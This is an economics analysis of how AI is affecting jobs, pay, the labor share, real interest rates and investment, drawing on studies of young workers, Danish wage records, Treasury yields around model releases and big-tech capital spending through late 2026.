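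The main objection to both studies is timing. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Morgan Frank and colleagues found similar results. For AI to explain the second study's results, firms would also have had to cut junior hiring within months of ChatGPT's release, when few had reorganized anything.

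Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects all of a firm's hiring equally. But high interest rates could lead a firm to cancel software projects while it keeps hiring salespeople, and the comparison would not remove that effect.

The second study is more vulnerable to differences between firms. Companies that advertise for AI specialists are not typical, and many may have hired too many junior staff in 2021, in which case they would have cut back even without AI. Together, the two studies make it plausible that AI has affected young workers, but neither separates that effect from the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

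### The rest of the workforce

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had average effects close to zero on earnings and hours in Denmark. Their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

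Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, and only 3 to 7 percent of that gain reached their pay. If 5 percent of a 3 percent gain reached pay, pay would rise by 0.15 percent, or about $90 a year for someone who earns $60,000.

This is stronger evidence about pay than most US studies offer, because it uses official records and data on who used AI. But the records end in 2024, when people mostly used chatbots and not agents that could finish long tasks. Following people who already had jobs would also reveal little about graduates looking for their first one. Denmark's collective agreements may keep pay from adjusting quickly in either direction.

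Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the three scenarios, reached a similar conclusion for the United States in July 2026. He argued that AI had not materially raised unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). There were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not risen relative to other workers'. He also does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, a forecast that others can check.

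An analysis by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag supports McCrory. Brookings reports that they found unemployment rose less among workers more exposed to AI, and that this mostly held across several measures of exposure. By September 2026, layoffs had hardly changed, at 1.6 million a month, and job openings had risen to 7.5 million, according to Times of Oman.

McCrory's argument is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warnings. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That window runs to May 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

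Unemployment figures can miss the damage that the studies of young workers describe. A graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation, so a comparison between occupations leaves that person out. Other young people may go back to school or accept worse jobs. McCrory acknowledged weaker hiring of young workers in exposed roles. Pay can also fall while unemployment stays low. In a version of the extreme scenario where wages adjust immediately, only 2.6 percent of knowledge workers are unemployed in 2030, slightly fewer than normal, but knowledge workers' pay is more than 42 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

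Young workers could be losing many opportunities even if McCrory is right about the economy as a whole. About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a third of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent decline in those jobs would mean about 500,000 fewer, or 0.3 percent of US employment. Even if none of those people found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown.

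### The combinations to look for

Each view makes a different prediction for the three measures together:

| By the start of 2030 | Modest-gains view | Delayed-gains view | Fast-transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the labor share | A fall of about half a point | Small so far, larger in the 2030s | A fall of up to 15 points |
| Real pay | Grows about as fast as productivity | The same, until the boom starts | Falls for knowledge workers and rises fast for others |
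| Unemployment | About 4 percent | About 4 percent | Up to 12 percent, or near normal if knowledge workers' pay falls enough |

*The first and last columns follow the modest and extreme scenarios. The middle column is a rough estimate.*

The record-low labor share does not fit any of these columns especially well. It is weak evidence against the J-curve explanation of slow growth, which depends on large hidden investment. Because the statistics include the pay for reorganization but not its output, hidden investment should make the measured labor share too high. If hidden investment equaled 5 percent of measured output, a true share of 57 percent would appear as 60 percent. The evidence is only weak because the share could still fall for other reasons.

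The hardest combination to explain without AI would be several years in which productivity grows more than 3 percent a year, the labor share falls by more than a percentage point a year, and the pay of accountants and programmers drops relative to that of nurses and electricians. A recession would reduce output. Greater market power would raise profits, but there is no reason it would speed up productivity growth or hurt office workers most. Moving office work to cheaper countries could produce much of this pattern, but it would also sharply increase US imports of business services.

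So far only the fall in the labor share has come close to that pace. Productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year, and the clearest weakness in occupations exposed to AI is among workers under 26.

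## What investment and asset prices imply

Bond and share prices could reveal a coming boom years before pay or productivity does, because investors who expect one can profit by acting early. In mid-November 2026, long-term US interest rates after inflation were about 2.9 percent, which is high by recent standards but far below what they would be under standard theory if investors expected double-digit growth. The largest technology companies are spending as if AI will become much more productive, but their spending alone implies only an ordinary boom for the whole economy.

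Prices and spending plans reflect what people believe about AI rather than what it has achieved. The risk of losing money gives investors a reason to be careful, but the same risk did not stop companies from laying too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s.

### Interest rates and expected growth

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save and may want to borrow. If most people felt this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract scarce savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. In the simplest model:

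real interest rate = impatience + (expected growth ÷ ψ)

Growth here means yearly growth in consumption per person. Impatience is the interest rate people would want for delaying spending even if they expected no growth. The parameter ψ (psi) measures how readily people change the timing of their spending when interest rates change, and economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. If impatience is 1 percent and ψ is 1, expected growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

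| Expected growth | Real rate if ψ = 0.5 | If ψ = 1 | If ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 2 percent | 5 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent | 11 percent | 6 percent |
| 30 percent | 61 percent | 31 percent | 16 percent |

Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth, though their observations overlap in time. In a January 2023 post, they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

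The best measure of US real rates is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The 10-year real yield was 2.92 percent on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). With ψ at 1, that yield implies expected growth of 1.9 percent a year, about the US average for the past 150 years.

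But the formula is a poor guide to the level of rates. The 30-year real yield fell to −0.44 percent in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). By the formula, investors expected consumption per person to shrink by 1.4 percent a year for 30 years, but hardly anyone expected such a decline.

Changes in real rates may be more informative, and the rise since 2021 is large. In August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The rise could support predictions of a fast transformation, but there are other explanations. Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock, which can raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates high. *How is AI influencing interest rates?*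 (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, says data centers also push rates up by competing with other borrowers for money, although weaker housing investment has offset this so far. An ordinary boom could also raise real rates. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, notes that they rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point.

A moderate yield also doesn't show that investors have ruled out explosive growth. Suppose they expect 2 percent growth for five years, followed by five years of either 2 or 30 percent:

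| Chance of 30 percent growth in years 6 to 10 | 10-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 25 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.7 percent |
| Certain | 17 percent |

*Calculated with impatience at 1 percent and ψ at 1.*

When the probability of a takeoff is low, raising it increases the yield only slowly, because people value a safe bond most if the takeoff never comes. Today's yield is therefore evidence that investors do not consider a takeoff in the early 2030s likely. It cannot be used to tell whether they give it a 10 percent chance or none, because the yields in those two cases differ by only 0.8 points, much less than the formula's errors.

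### Why rates could mislead in either direction

High rates could also reflect fear of extinction, because people who think AI might kill everyone have less reason to save. In the formula, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about a point to the real rate. A real rate of 6 percent could mean that investors expect 5 percent growth, or 2 percent growth and a 3 percent chance of extinction each year.

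Competition for wealth could also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which workers' income shifts to the owners of AI, and each household's share of the AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, interest rates rise substantially before AI arrives, even though many households expect to lose their wages.

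In a later model by the same economist, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares. An office worker who owns none and expects to lose her job to AI will want to save more, and safe bonds are a natural place to put the money.

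Chow and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates also might not rise if AI makes the future much more uncertain, or if it creates products so appealing that people value an extra dollar as much as before, however rich they become.

These objections weaken the conclusion that low rates rule out abundance. They matter less when interpreting very high rates. A 10-year real yield above 6 percent, with inflation under control and no doubts about government debt, would be hard to explain without a big change in what investors expect from AI, though they might be expecting worse outcomes rather than better ones.

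### Bond yields around AI releases

Comparing interest rates just before and after AI news helps separate its effect from some of the other influences on rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks.

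To check whether this was a coincidence, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Over the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure is 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but not around the other 13.

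This is the opposite of what the simple formula implies under abundance, where faster AI progress should raise growth expectations and yields. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain it, each release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected annual growth would total about 1.5 percentage points, most of normal US growth. They find these numbers surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible.

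Other explanations are compatible with rising growth expectations. AI news might make wealthy people richer, and they save much of what they gain. It might also make US government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron favor this second explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, reasoning that faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. But Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default.

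Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely.

The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it does not show whether they expect abundance. The average yield change around a release was also small, just over a third of the 0.29-point rise in the 10-year real yield between November 6 and 16, 2026.

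### What five companies' spending implies

Companies' investments show what they expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) studied capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which totaled $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

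They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete every year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. If AI became 2.7 times as productive, the companies would want 2.7 times as much capital, or about $1,670 billion. Building that stock and maintaining it from 2024 through 2027 would cost about $2,450 billion, which matches the actual and projected spending:

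productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

Three quarters of that money was still a forecast or an estimate for 2026 and 2027. With fewer years of spending, the same method gives a much smaller boom:

| Spending included | Total | Implied productivity multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025, actual | $607 billion | 1.4 |
| 2024–2026, with the forecast for 2026 | $1,362 billion | 2.0 |
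| 2024–2027, with the estimate for 2027 | $2,452 billion | 2.7 |

*The first two rows adapt Wachter and Wachter's formula to fewer years.*

The multiple of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before the boom. For the whole economy, it means about 5 percent more GDP by 2030. Larger gains require further booms of the same size, and Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030:

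| Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 5 percent | 0.8 points |
| One | 50 percent | 20 percent | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25 percent | 58 percent | 8.3 points |

Only the first row follows from the spending itself. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent figure to represent maximum uncertainty, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* advises treating the other two rows as unlikely extremes. The spending therefore implies a gain well above the modest-gains view but slightly below the 1 to 1.5 points a year that past general-purpose technologies added. By this method, even a trillion dollars a year in capital spending does not imply double-digit growth.

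Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong. Each company might also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Wachter and Wachter test this by calculating the boom each company would need if it expected to be the only survivor. The multiples range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the investment still implies a boom even if the companies are racing for dominance. Managers could also be too cautious and spend too little, in which case the true gain would be larger.

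Their model gives another reason to be careful about reading interest rates as a measure of expected growth. Expected long-term growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because investors are so unsure whether the booms will come.

### Data centers raise GDP before AI does

Statisticians count a new data center as investment, so building one raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Imported equipment reduces the effect. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion.

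Soto and colleagues estimated these effects for software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment. From 2025 through early 2026, this spending added meaningfully to US growth, but imports offset much of that contribution in the quarters when they jumped. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth, or roughly 0.4 percentage points, of the 2.2 percent growth in real GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

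The contribution to growth depends on how much spending changes, not on how high it is. In this invented example, the rest of a $31 trillion economy stays the same:

| Year | AI investment | Effect on GDP growth, no imports | Effect if half is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 billion | | |
| 2 | $800 billion | +1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 3 | $800 billion | None | None |
| 4 | $400 billion | −1.3 points | −0.6 points |

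The five companies' spending will keep adding to growth only if they keep raising it. Their worldwide spending in 2026 already equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

Investment can also raise labor productivity by giving workers more capital, so fast growth in GDP and productivity during a building boom is weak evidence of abundance. The evidence would be stronger if growth stayed high and households consumed more after AI investment leveled off.

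### The fall in AI shares

On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The government announced unexpectedly strong productivity growth the same day. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

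Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Expensive financing or political opposition could delay AI's benefits without making it less useful. Low returns could mean that AI is disappointing, or that competition is making it too cheap for its sellers to earn much, which would be good for abundance.

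A standard formula shows why the price alone cannot distinguish these causes:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

Wachter and Wachter infer that investors expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year after inflation, based on a required return of about 8 percent and a dividend yield of about 1 percent. But the required return includes an assumed 5-point reward for the risk of owning shares. If investors wanted only 3 points, the implied growth would be below 5 percent.

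With their figures, a share that pays a $1 dividend is worth $100. Any of these changes would cut its price by 23 percent:

| What changes | Before | After | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return | 8.0 percent | 8.3 percent | $77 |
| Expected dividend growth | 7.0 percent | 6.7 percent | $77 |
| Next year's dividend, because competition lowers profits | $1.00 | $0.77 | $77 |

*Each row treats the change as permanent, so it exaggerates the effect of a temporary one.*

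Better growth prospects could lower share prices. Chow and colleagues point out that expected growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. The net effect depends on how readily people shift spending between now and later when interest rates change (the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ).

Comparing different companies' shares would narrow down the cause of a fall in AI shares. If higher interest rates were responsible, shares in companies outside AI whose profits lie far in the future, such as young drug developers, should have fallen too. If competition among AI sellers was responsible, their shares should have fallen while those of companies that buy a lot of AI held up or rose.
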